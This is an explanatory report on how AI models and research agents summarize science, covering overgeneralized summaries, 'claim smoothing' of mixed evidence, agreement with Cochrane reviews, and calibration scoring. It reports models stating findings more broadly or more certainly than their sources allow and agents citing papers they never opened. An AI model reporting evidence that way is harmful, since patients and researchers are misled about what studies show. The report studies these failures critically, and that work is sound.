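| Among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of related cancers | DeepSeek: the study concluded that it "is associated" with a lower incidence "in adults with obesity" | Little besides the tense |
| After diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | ChatGPT-4o: every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | An association became a cause |
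| A procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" | DeepSeek: it "is a safe and effective treatment option" | The summary adds that the treatment works |
| Two doses of dulaglutide were better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people over 26 weeks | LLaMA 3.3: the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them | The doses and the time limit disappeared, and the summary adds safety |

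The first summary keeps the population, the comparison with patients who had no surgery, and the attribution to the study. It would mislead few doctors. The second could lead a patient to expect a benefit that the study didn't establish. The coding scheme still counts each as one overgeneralization because it has no category for causal claims.

The survey by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggested that tense alone has only a modest effect on lay readers. This is another reason not to treat the rates in the first table as rates of misleading summaries.

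In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that the study measures how far a summary departs from an abstract's wording, but offers no way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference. He thinks readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and that an abstract is too cautious a standard because authors do most of their interpreting in the discussion section.

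Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be justified and useful, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get one that keeps the text's scope. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research". Many of the broader claims contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", but Peters and Chin-Yee reply that the original researchers may have avoided even a hedged generalization because they lacked the evidence for it.

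That answer is sound if the standard is faithfulness to the original text. For a user who wants to know what is true, a broader sentence may be better or worse than the original, and the study can't show which. Even a well-supported generic claim, such as the one about statins, would count against a summary of a single trial reported in the past tense.

The evidence gives less support to Grawitch's claim that abstracts are unusually cautious. According to the ratings in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, authors tend to be least confident in the discussion, although the ratings measured confidence instead of scope and covered only one publisher's journals. Peters and Chin-Yee's data provide a more direct test, because the models also summarized full articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in those summaries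 as in the articles (confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71). If the models were only doing what authors normally do in a discussion, the gap should have been much smaller.

Grawitch's argument about the expert summaries is stronger. *NEJM Journal Watch* is a demanding standard because its writers know the field and write for other doctors. Its summaries used generalized conclusions about as often as the original articles did (odds ratio 1.35, P = 0.31). Peters and Chin-Yee agree that press officers and marketing departments might exaggerate more. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media. A chatbot could therefore exaggerate more than a medical expert but no more than the news article a patient would otherwise have read.

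### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models generally broadened claims more. With the plain prompt, the average rate for medical abstracts was 38.5% for the four older models and 52% for the six newer ones. But only two of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, had higher rates than every older model. Without those two, the newer models' average falls to 39.5%, almost the same as the older models' average.

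Comparing models from the same company gives the claim more support. The rate rose from 51% to 89% between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3, and from 19% to 31% to 40% across the three Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 34% to 50% to 65%, then fell to 41% with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5 was a research preview. They suggest that fully developed models may generalize more because companies have optimized them further for users, but one model is too little evidence for that.

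How the researchers accessed the models may also have affected the results. They tested the older models mostly through programming interfaces, where they could set the temperature, and most of the newer ones through public websites, where companies can add instructions that users don't see. For full articles, GPT-4 Turbo's odds ratio compared with the experts was 2.1 through the programming interface and 3.2, 3.5 and 6.5 in three rounds through the ChatGPT website. For abstracts, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the websites' settings and a temperature of 0.7. LLaMA 3.3, which they used through a programming interface, also had the highest rate of all.

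All ten models are now old. Grawitch used the three original prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the paper itself, and their summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalization. He presents this as an anecdote, and a test on one article is no stronger evidence than that.

Belem and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a replication on models from 2026, although it measures certainty instead of breadth. They had GPT-5.4-mini compare each source with a model's version, without labels and in both orders, and decide which expressed the main finding with more certainty. To check its ratings, they had 129 people rate 240 pairs. People often disagreed with one another (agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated better with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34).

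The researchers then had five models rewrite or summarize 500 abstracts from the life and social sciences. This table shows how often claims became more certain, and the ratio of claims that became more certain to claims that became less certain.

| Model | Claims that became more certain | Increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% | 6.3 |
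| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.7% | 10.8 |

These figures are shares of individual claims. If each summary contained four claims, and each claim independently had a 20% chance of becoming more certain, 59% of summaries would include at least one such change. The figures are provisional because nobody has compared the judge's ratings of whole documents with human ratings.

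The order of the models is almost the reverse of Peters and Chin-Yee's. Llama 3.3 had by far the highest rate in their study and one of the lowest here, while a Claude model had one of the lowest rates in their study and a different version was near the highest here. The studies also measured different properties, one breadth and the other certainty. Even so, a user can't assume from an earlier version's good result on one measure that a company's models summarize reliably.

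All five models are small or fairly cheap to run. The researchers also tested larger ones on a harder task, rewriting single findings in the style of a newspaper. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 50% of the findings sound more certain, compared with 40% for Sonnet 4.6 and 32% for Opus 4.7. The rate fell from 23% for GPT-5.4 nano to 15% for the full GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 50% for two Gemini models. Greater capability sometimes reduces the problem and doesn't seem to worsen it, which counts against the idea that models get steadily worse with each generation.

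Repeated paraphrasing can make overstatement more common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

### Other comparisons with human summaries

Most other comparisons of models with human writers rated overall quality and didn't check whether claims grew broader. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources ranged from novels and legal texts to scientific papers rewritten as news. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a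 five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more coherent.

For the science news in that study, the ranking of human and AI summaries depended on what their claims were checked against. When Liu and colleagues used only the source paper, the human summaries scored below the models' average, but when they also used outside knowledge, the human summaries came out ahead. The human writers had added background that was true but wasn't in the paper. A strict test of faithfulness counts such additions as errors, just as Peters and Chin-Yee's method counts well-founded generics as errors.

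Very short summaries leave the least room for qualifications. For *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected more than 35,000 notes of about 25 words that researchers had written on papers in their bibliographies, and had five open models summarize the same abstracts. The models stayed closer to the original wording, with 33% to 40% of the words in their summaries not appearing in the abstract, compared with 46% in the researchers' notes. Lyu and Ke did not measure the scope of claims, but in their example an expert broadens one. The abstract describes locating a gene region that affects milk production in cattle, and the researcher wrote that the paper shows how to apply the method "in farm animals". That may well be a fair inference, and an expert is in a good position to make it.

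Small medical studies give mixed results. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), summaries by specialists scored slightly better than those of three models overall, though Claude Sonnet's were about as good. The specialists correctly identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result from a test of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on guidance about knee rehabilitation. Neither study was designed to measure whether claims became broader.

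Models sometimes add cautions that people leave out. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* compared notes that people and ChatGPT wrote about papers. Both assessors found that ChatGPT was far more likely to comment on a paper's quality and context, without being asked. It also tended to make more errors, and some of its cautions were wrong. In 6 of 15 notes, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" when the correct term was publication bias. Counting broad conclusions would not capture these cautions, whether useful or mistaken.

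Qualifications seem to be among the details that change most. *MedConclusion* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash biomedical abstracts without their conclusions, then compared what the models wrote with the original conclusions. Free-form summaries usually kept the broad meaning but differed in numbers, level of detail and limits on scope. The comparison doesn't show whether the models' limits were looser or tighter than the originals.

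### Why might models broaden claims?

Models may overgeneralize because they imitate their training data. Papers, press releases and news stories are full of generics, so a present-tense statement may be the most probable way to continue a sentence about a finding. An AI executive quoted by Live Science blames simplified science journalism in particular. A model could be imitating the usual style of science writing instead of the text in front of it, which would answer Peters's objection, in the university's press release, that summaries contained generalizations even when the source didn't. The results of Belem and colleagues fit this idea. The models they tested distorted scientific findings more than they distorted sentences from radiology reports, which have firm conventions for expressing doubt, and two models distorted findings much more when asked for newspaper style.

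Peters and Chin-Yee put more weight on preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If people prefer confident answers that seem widely applicable, the model will learn to give them. Belem and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that models began to favour expressions of certainty after this kind of training. That work used question answering, so it doesn't establish that preference training changes summaries.

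Models might also strengthen claims they are already inclined to endorse. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to treat scientific sources as reliable, as a defence against misinformation, and that the models overrate scientific claims as a result. Belem and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking models to rate their support for or opposition to each finding before rewriting it. These ratings had almost no relation to whether the rewritten finding became more certain (a correlation of about −0.1). Shortening the text did not fully explain the change in certainty either, because the change remained when the researchers compared versions of matching length.

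Developers could test whether imitation or preference training makes summaries too broad by having the same model summarize the same abstracts before and after preference training. If the summaries were too broad before, imitation would be the more likely cause. If they became too broad only afterwards, developers could change what they ask people to reward, for example by showing them the source and asking which summary keeps its qualifications.

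## What happens when AI systems search and combine many papers?

AI systems often merge mixed or conditional evidence from several sources into a claim more decisive than those sources support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, they checked 5,674 main conclusions in reports by seven AI systems. Between 23% and 93% of the conclusions needed more than an added caveat to match the evidence, depending on the system and the questions.

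### What a research agent sees

A research agent is a language model that runs its own searches and writes a report with citations. It sends a query to a search tool, which returns a list of results, usually with a title, link and excerpt for each. The agent can then open a page, search again or start writing, so it can cite a paper without opening it.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote 65 reports answering questions about AI research and opened only 95 of the 496 documents (19%) it cited. In 45 of the reports, it opened none. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. That is well under half the length of a 250-word abstract, so an excerpt can easily include a result but omit the sentence that limits it.

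On the same questions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened 28% of the documents it cited, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 1%. The Claude figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. Singha Roy and colleagues could count the full pages a model fetched, but could not measure how much text it received with its search results. Sonnet 5 may therefore have read much more than the 2% of cited documents that it opened. Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the finished report and its links, so nobody outside Google can make the same count.

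QUEST, an open-source agent, opened 74% of the documents it cited but never received the pages themselves. It specifies a goal for each visit, and a second model reads the page and returns a short summary with selected evidence. If the goal is to find out whether a method works, the summary may leave out a paragraph about where the method fails.

### Which tools can read the full paper?

Most literature tools can search far more abstracts than full papers, largely because of paywalls. *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*, a help page updated in July 2026, explains that Elsevier's Scopus AI, for example, compares a question with the abstracts of documents published since 2003 and writes a summary from those it finds. The first summary cites up to 20 papers, and a "Deep Research" report considers up to 40. The tool favours papers that are relevant, recent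 and highly cited, but none of these qualities shows that a study was done well. Elsevier says it designed the tool to give an answer based on "a consensus from the academic literature", which could lead it to understate disagreement between papers.

Elicit, a tool for literature reviews, searches 138 million papers. Elicit says it can read the full text if the paper is open access, or if the user has a journal subscription and installs a browser extension. Otherwise it uses the title and abstract. In an undated email to users, Elicit said that an average report uses the full text of 40% of its papers, up from 30%. When someone screens papers for a systematic review, Elicit shows how many it couldn't obtain in full, and suggests including them based on the abstract if the review's methods allow it.

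Consensus, a search engine that answers research questions, has the same limitation. The librarian Aaron Tay reports in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that the tool has full text only for open-access articles and a small number from publisher partnerships. University of New Brunswick Libraries warned users in 2026 that Consensus gets much of its information from abstracts alone. Other AI systems can use Consensus to search for papers. Anthropic's *Consensus* page for Claude users lists search and full-text retrieval as separate tools, so Claude has to take an extra step to read beyond the abstract.

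The nonprofit research institute Ai2 runs Asta, which searches 100 million abstracts and 12.4 million full texts. For an earlier system, OpenScholar, Ai2 indexed excerpts from the full texts of 45 million open-access papers. AI systems can therefore search full texts on a large scale, but the model still receives excerpts chosen for their relevance to the question.

Google Scholar Labs probably has the best access to full text. Google (2025) says it splits a question into topics and relationships and searches Scholar for all of them. A Google spokesperson quoted by infoDOCKET (2025), a library news site, said the tool's explanation of how a paper answers the question comes from the full text "if available". Tay notes that publishers often let Google's crawlers index articles that users can't open. This gives the model more text to work from, but users without a subscription can't check its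 explanations against the articles.

The papers a general-purpose agent can read depend on its user's access. According to Anthropic's *Literature access* page, Claude first looks for an open-access copy, then tries publishers for which the user has supplied a key, and then the user's library. The page also states that "no key bypasses a paywall".

Whether a tool reads a paper in full therefore depends on how the paper was published, and has little to do with its quality or importance. Tay expects good full-text coverage in computer science, high-energy physics and genomics, but mostly abstracts in the humanities and many social sciences. A single answer may also combine the full text of one paper, including its reservations, with only the abstract of another that has just as many reservations in its discussion section.

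Technical limits, as well as paywalls, can keep AI systems from reading full papers. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that inspire new research, indexes only titles and abstracts because common search methods handle long documents poorly. In an additional experiment, agents could open the full texts, but each read was limited to 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper, so an agent that opened a paper may still have missed more than half of it.

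### How SmoothScore works

Most citation-checking software tests whether a source supports a claim. A smoothed claim can pass because some source usually does support it, even though other sources, or other parts of the same one, contradict or qualify it. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore built SmoothScore, which compares each conclusion in a report with everything relevant in the documents the report cites.

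First, a model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It is instructed to keep every hedge and condition, because a careless extraction would create the overstatement that the method is meant to detect.

Two more agents then read the full text of each cited document. One collects evidence for the claim, and the other looks for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies it. Another model sorts the findings into topics, so that evidence about a method's speed, for example, is compared with other evidence about speed. GPT-5 finally scores the claim from 1 to 5 according to the smallest correction that would make it match the evidence:

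- 1: The claim can stand as written.
- 2: It needs an added caveat, but the conclusion stays the same.
- 3: Its scope, comparison or level of certainty has to change, though its general direction is right.
- 4: It has to become a much narrower or a mixed conclusion.
- 5: It needs a different conclusion.

The researchers call a claim materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5.

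The score doesn't come from counting the evidence on each side. One report predicted that a form of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, "will become a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 items of evidence for this and 77 against it, but the claim scored only 2. Most of the objections concerned tasks where the method works badly, which need not keep it from becoming mainstream.

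### How often the systems smooth

The table shows the percentage of claims that were materially smoothed on each of four sets of questions, and the lowest and highest rates of severe smoothing across the four.

| System | ResearcherBench (65 questions) | ScholarQA-CS2 (25) | DeepResearch Bench II (18) | ResearchRubrics (17) | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1–3% |
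| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 23–35% |

Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, an average of 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with 9 for Luna. The extra material doesn't seem to explain much of the smoothing. When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those with more citations were hardly more smoothed (a correlation of 0.03), and longer ones were only slightly more smoothed (0.12).

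Some of the smoothing is ordinary overgeneralization. Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning generalizes to new situations while fine-tuning on examples "tends to memorize training data". The cited papers contained good evidence for this but also direct evidence of the reverse, and the claim scored 4. Other reports present a question as settled when their sources leave it open. One claimed that a technique for training a model across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data, but the sources showed only that the technique reduces the problem. That claim scored 5.

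A third pattern, which can't occur in a summary of one simple result, is assuming that findings supported separately also hold in combination. One report described three ways to make models cheaper to run and concluded that using them together "ensures" that very large models won't become slow. Each technique had evidence behind it, but nobody had tested the combination. Similarly, if two drugs each lower blood pressure by 10 points, that doesn't show that a patient who takes both will see a drop of 20.

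The question can also encourage smoothing. Many of the clearest cases came from questions about which of two approaches is more promising and why. Having to choose one can lead an agent to leave out the conditions under which the other does better.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims themselves without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher for 56% of the claims and was within one point for 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often (58% and 96%). Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. But when GPT-5 rated a claim as materially smoothed, the first researcher agreed only 62% of the time.

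The rates also depend heavily on which model judges the claims. On the same 73 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna's an average score of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5 and 1.96 from the first researcher. Far more claims would have counted as smoothed with Sonnet as the judge. But all the judges ranked the systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

GPT-5 rated Luna, another OpenAI model, more leniently than the first researcher did, and rated DR Tulu and Gemini more harshly. Bias towards OpenAI models probably doesn't explain the gap between Luna and Gemini, because judge models from Anthropic and Google also put Luna well ahead. But the 73 claims checked by hand came only from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, so nobody has checked by hand whether the Claude models really smooth twice as much as OpenAI's.

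At least 90 of the 125 questions were about computing, a field with few primary outcomes or standard ways of pooling results. The rates could be higher or lower in medicine.

SmoothScore measures faithfulness to the cited documents. If a report cites five papers that all exaggerate in the same way, it can repeat the exaggeration and score 1. A report that cites only one side of a dispute can also score 1, because the judge isn't given the other side.

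### Does reading the whole paper help?

To test whether the agents smoothed because they hadn't read enough, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again. In some conditions, they turned off web search and gave the model the full text of every document its first report had cited. In some, they told the model to state the setting in which a result was shown, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly justified it.

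| Condition | Luna: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped at least a little on its own, and the instructions helped Sonnet 5 quite a lot. Together, the changes removed more than half of the smoothing in both models. Luna's separate improvements add up to about 10 percentage points, but using both changes improved its result by 17. This is probably because a model has to see a disagreement before it can report it, and even then may leave it out unless asked to include it.

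These instructions also cover what tends to go wrong, such as scope and certainty, both of which were missing from the accuracy prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee.

The corrected claims often kept the same message. For example, in every condition, Luna recommended combining several safeguards when asked how hospitals could train a shared model without pooling patient records. When given the documents and the instructions, it added that its sources didn't show this would entirely remove the technical or legal barriers, and the claim's score went from 3 to 1.

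The experiment's scale doesn't penalize excessive caution, so a model could lower its score by hedging conclusions that deserve confidence. The reports were longer than the originals and had only about 10% fewer main conclusions, so they hadn't become empty, but a measure of calibration would need to count both overconfidence and excessive caution as errors. The experiment also reused the documents the model had chosen in its first attempt, often without opening them, and reading the full texts can't correct a one-sided selection.

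In another experiment, the researchers had both models revise their reports, then graded the revisions against experts' lists of what a good answer should contain. Revising without new material raised Luna's score by 0.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 1.1. Revising with the cited documents raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7. The evidence SmoothScore had collected worked at least as well (4.4 and 12.0) and was only a fifth to a tenth as long. An agent may therefore not need to reread every paper, as long as the full texts have been searched for both support and objections.

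Full texts don't always do better than abstracts in studies that compare the two more directly. *SQuAI* (2025) describes a system that splits a scientific question into parts and assigns them to several agents. Compared with ordinary retrieval, the system improved scores by 0.068 to 0.088 when it used only abstracts and by 0.016 to 0.071 when it used full texts. Each setting had its own baseline, so these gains don't show that abstracts gave better answers. With full texts, the answers addressed the question better, but more of the retrieved material was irrelevant. Faithfulness was above 0.95 in both settings.

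That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because an answer that is faithful to the abstracts repeats any spin in them. A better test would use trials whose abstracts are known to be misleading, such as the 30 from Boutron's set, and compare a model's answers from the abstracts with its answers from the full papers. The full papers might not help much, though, because their conclusions contain spin about as often as the abstracts do.

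### Do models agree with systematic reviews?

In medicine, researchers can compare a model's conclusion with one that experts reached from the same studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for its rigor. Each of the 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient. It receives the relevant studies, so the test measures only how well it combines evidence, not how well it searches.

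The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviews on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60%. Random guessing would give 20%. Models that reason before answering weren't consistently better, and additional medical training usually made a model worse. Accuracy also fell as the studies got longer. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long studies better. Luna smoothed less when it had the full documents, which typically totaled about 78,000 words per question.

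The models did best when the review had found a clear difference and worst when it had called the effect uncertain. They tended to avoid "uncertain" and pick a more definite answer. Both versions of the fulvestrant abstract blurred the distinction between "no difference" and "uncertain effect", and a model that can't tell them apart will turn weak evidence into a firm answer.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models don't discount weak studies as human experts do. The models were less accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Their accuracy also depended on how many of the individual studies supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% when none did.

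The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study pointed to. The questions with no agreement are therefore ones that DeepSeek had already answered wrongly when given each study on its own, so a low score on them is unsurprising.

A review can also be right to reach a conclusion that none of its studies seems to support. Suppose three trials each give a drug to 300 people and a placebo to another 300, and in every trial 10% of the drug group and 15% of the placebo group have a stroke. No trial is significant alone (P is about 0.06), but together they are strong evidence that the drug works (P is about 0.001). If a model reads the three nonsignificant results and answers "no difference", its mistake is counting the results instead of pooling them, not relying too much on weak studies.

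Some literature tools count studies in a similar way. The Consensus Meter labels papers "yes", "no", "mixed" or "possibly" and shows the share of each. Tay points out that specialists in evidence synthesis abandoned this kind of vote counting decades ago, because a study of 50 people counts as much as one of 5,000 and a tiny effect as much as a large one. The tool does give some information about quality, which a user who looked only at the percentages would miss. When Tay asked whether chess lessons improve children's school performance, it labeled 41% of the papers "yes" and 24% "no", but none of the "yes" papers had one of the stronger study designs.

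There is some evidence that poor sources still mislead research agents in 2026. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study in which a single misleading document led agents to draw false conclusions in their final reports.

Asking a model to be more critical isn't always enough. In a second version of the MedEvidence test, the prompt told models to summarize each study's design and participants and grade the strength of its evidence, but the models still did much worse when the studies disagreed with the review. The instructions that worked for Luna and Sonnet 5 came with complete documents, whereas MedEvidence had full texts for only 114 of its 329 articles and used abstracts for the rest. An abstract often omits how many patients dropped out or whether the doctors knew who was getting which treatment, so a model given only the abstract may be unable to mark a trial down for these flaws.

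## How can we measure whether a model's scientific beliefs are calibrated?

Researchers can measure calibration by asking a model how likely each of many scientific claims is to be true, then checking its answers against evidence it has not seen. The scoring is simple, but it is hard to find claims with a trustworthy answer that the model hasn't memorized. In the closest tests so far, recent models gave realistic ranges for the results of economics experiments, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. None of these tests compared spun abstracts with sound ones.

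### What counts as a belief

A model's belief can mean at least three things in practice. The simplest is the probability it states when asked a question, such as "70%" for "How likely is it that this drug prevents strokes?"

A calibrated model's answers should also stay consistent when the wording changes. A model that gives a 70% chance that a drug prevents strokes should give a 30% chance that it doesn't. If it answers 70% to both questions, neither number is very reliable. Earlier experiments on trial abstracts found that models often contradicted themselves even when asked the same question twice, so a tester should ask each question more than once.

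The third meaning of "belief" is reliance on the claim in a later task. When asked directly, a model might give a 60% probability that a drug prevents strokes, then write a patient leaflet stating that it does. For many users this is the most important meaning, because the leaflet affects the patient. It is also the hardest to score, because someone has to judge how much confidence the leaflet implies.

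Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to words as it reads or writes, instead of asking it a question. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciPredict* that these probabilities describe individual words rather than whole claims, and that companies often don't release them. A model may also assign a low probability to a true sentence just because it is oddly phrased.

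A stated probability is the most practical starting point because we can score it directly. The other measures can show whether the model's behavior is consistent with that probability.

### Why a faithfulness test misses inherited spin

A summary can be faithful or unfaithful to its source, and what it says can be true or false. All four combinations occur.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
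|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The abstract says that a drug works, the summary repeats it, and the drug works | The abstract spins a failed trial of a useless drug as a success, and the summary repeats it |
| Unfaithful | The abstract spins a failed trial, but the summary says that the trial did not show a benefit | The abstract reports a benefit in adults, the summary extends it to children, and the drug doesn't help children |

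A faithfulness test compares a summary with its source, such as the abstract of a drug trial. It would give the same two texts the same score whether or not the drug works, however good the grader is. The SmoothScore method used by Singha Roy and colleagues has the same limit, because it checks claims against the documents a report cites.

### What a favourable abstract should make a reader believe

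We can calculate how much confidence a favourable abstract deserves. Suppose 1,000 treatments are each tested in one trial, and half of the treatments work. The trials have 80% power, so a treatment that works has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. A treatment that doesn't work has a 5% chance.

On average, 400 of the 500 effective treatments and 25 of the 500 useless ones get a significant result. If abstracts are favourable only when the result is significant, a treatment with a favourable abstract has a 94% chance of being effective (400 out of 425).

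The other 575 trials are nonsignificant, and 475 of them tested useless treatments. If authors spin some of these trials into successes, most of the additional favourable abstracts will be about treatments that don't work.

| Nonsignificant trials with a favourable abstract | Favourable abstracts, treatment works | Favourable abstracts, treatment doesn't work | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
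| None | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 24% | 424 | 139 | 75% |
| 58% | 458 | 301 | 60% |

Both percentages come from Boutron's sample of 72 nonsignificant trials. The conclusions of 58% of the abstracts contained some spin, and Li and colleagues report that 24% focused only on the treatment's effectiveness. Much spin is mild, so 75% may be closer to the right answer for a reader who notices when authors admit that the main result was nonsignificant.

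If the abstract is unfavourable, the chance that the treatment works is 17% in every row, with or without spin, as long as authors spin the results of effective and useless treatments equally often. A reader who checks the primary outcome can do much better than 60%. The chance is 94% if the outcome was significant and 17% if it wasn't, regardless of the abstract.

These figures assume that half of treatments work. If only a fifth do, a treatment with a favourable abstract has an 80% chance of working when there is no spin, and a 28% chance when authors spin 58% of nonsignificant trials. The calculation treats "works" as yes or no, although a treatment can have a real effect that is too small to be useful. Authors may also be more likely to spin results that narrowly miss significance than results that are far from it, in which case spun abstracts would describe effective treatments more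 often than the table implies.

Publication bias can raise or lower the figures. If half of the nonsignificant trials are never published, half of the spun abstracts disappear with them, and the figure with spin rises from 60% to 72%. But if researchers test each treatment in three trials and publish only a significant one, a useless treatment has a 14% chance of a published success, and the figure without spin falls from 94% to 87%. Trying several analyses and reporting the best one has a similar effect.

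### How to score a set of probabilities

A calibration curve compares a model's stated probabilities with how often the claims are true. A researcher groups the claims by the probability the model gave, works out what share of each group is true, and plots that share against the probability. If the model is calibrated, the points lie near a diagonal line. Points below the line at high probabilities mean the model is overconfident.

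The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model assigns to each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose six of ten claims are true. A model that assigns 90% probability to every claim scores 0.01 on each true claim and 0.81 on each false one, for an average of 0.33. A model that assigns 60% to every claim scores 0.16 on each true claim and 0.36 on each false one, for an average of 0.24. A model that assigns 50% to every claim averages 0.25 regardless of how many are true.

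The model that assigns 60% is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but its estimates don't show which six are true. A more useful model might assign 80% to five of the claims, four of which are true, and 40% to the other five, two of which are true. This model is also calibrated, and it scores 0.20 because it discriminates between claims that are more and less likely to be true.

Splitting the Brier score into its components shows these differences. The score equals the uncertainty of the task, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for discrimination (which statisticians call resolution). When 60% of the claims are true, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

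| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A model can also discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to run to completion instead of stopping early. Given a random completed trial and a random stopped one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated the completed one higher about 77% of the time (an AUC of about 0.77, where chance is 0.50). But it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.223. Predicting the completion rate of older trials for every trial scored 0.193. Fezzi then adjusted all of DeepSeek's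 answers with a single formula fitted on other trials, which lowered its score to 0.148. This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct, but a formula like this can't help a model that can't tell good claims from bad ones.

### Where the right answers could come from

Each source of truth for such a test has its own weakness.

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results in a trial registry | The planned primary outcome and the figures, without the authors' interpretation | One trial can miss a real effect or find a false one |
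| Large replication projects | A second study of the same claim, with new data | A failed replication doesn't prove that the claim is false |
| Later systematic reviews | The results of many trials pooled | They often include the trial in question, and they can't pool unpublished results |
| Matched spun and neutral abstracts, such as Boutron's | A controlled comparison of wording | They don't show whether the treatment works |

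Memorized answers can affect measurements of calibration. Fezzi gave four models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment figure. The models still produced the correct eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which nobody could guess from a design. When they reported remembering how a trial ended, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. Asking a model whether it recognizes a trial doesn't help identify the memorized ones, because all four reported recognizing at least 89% of the trials.

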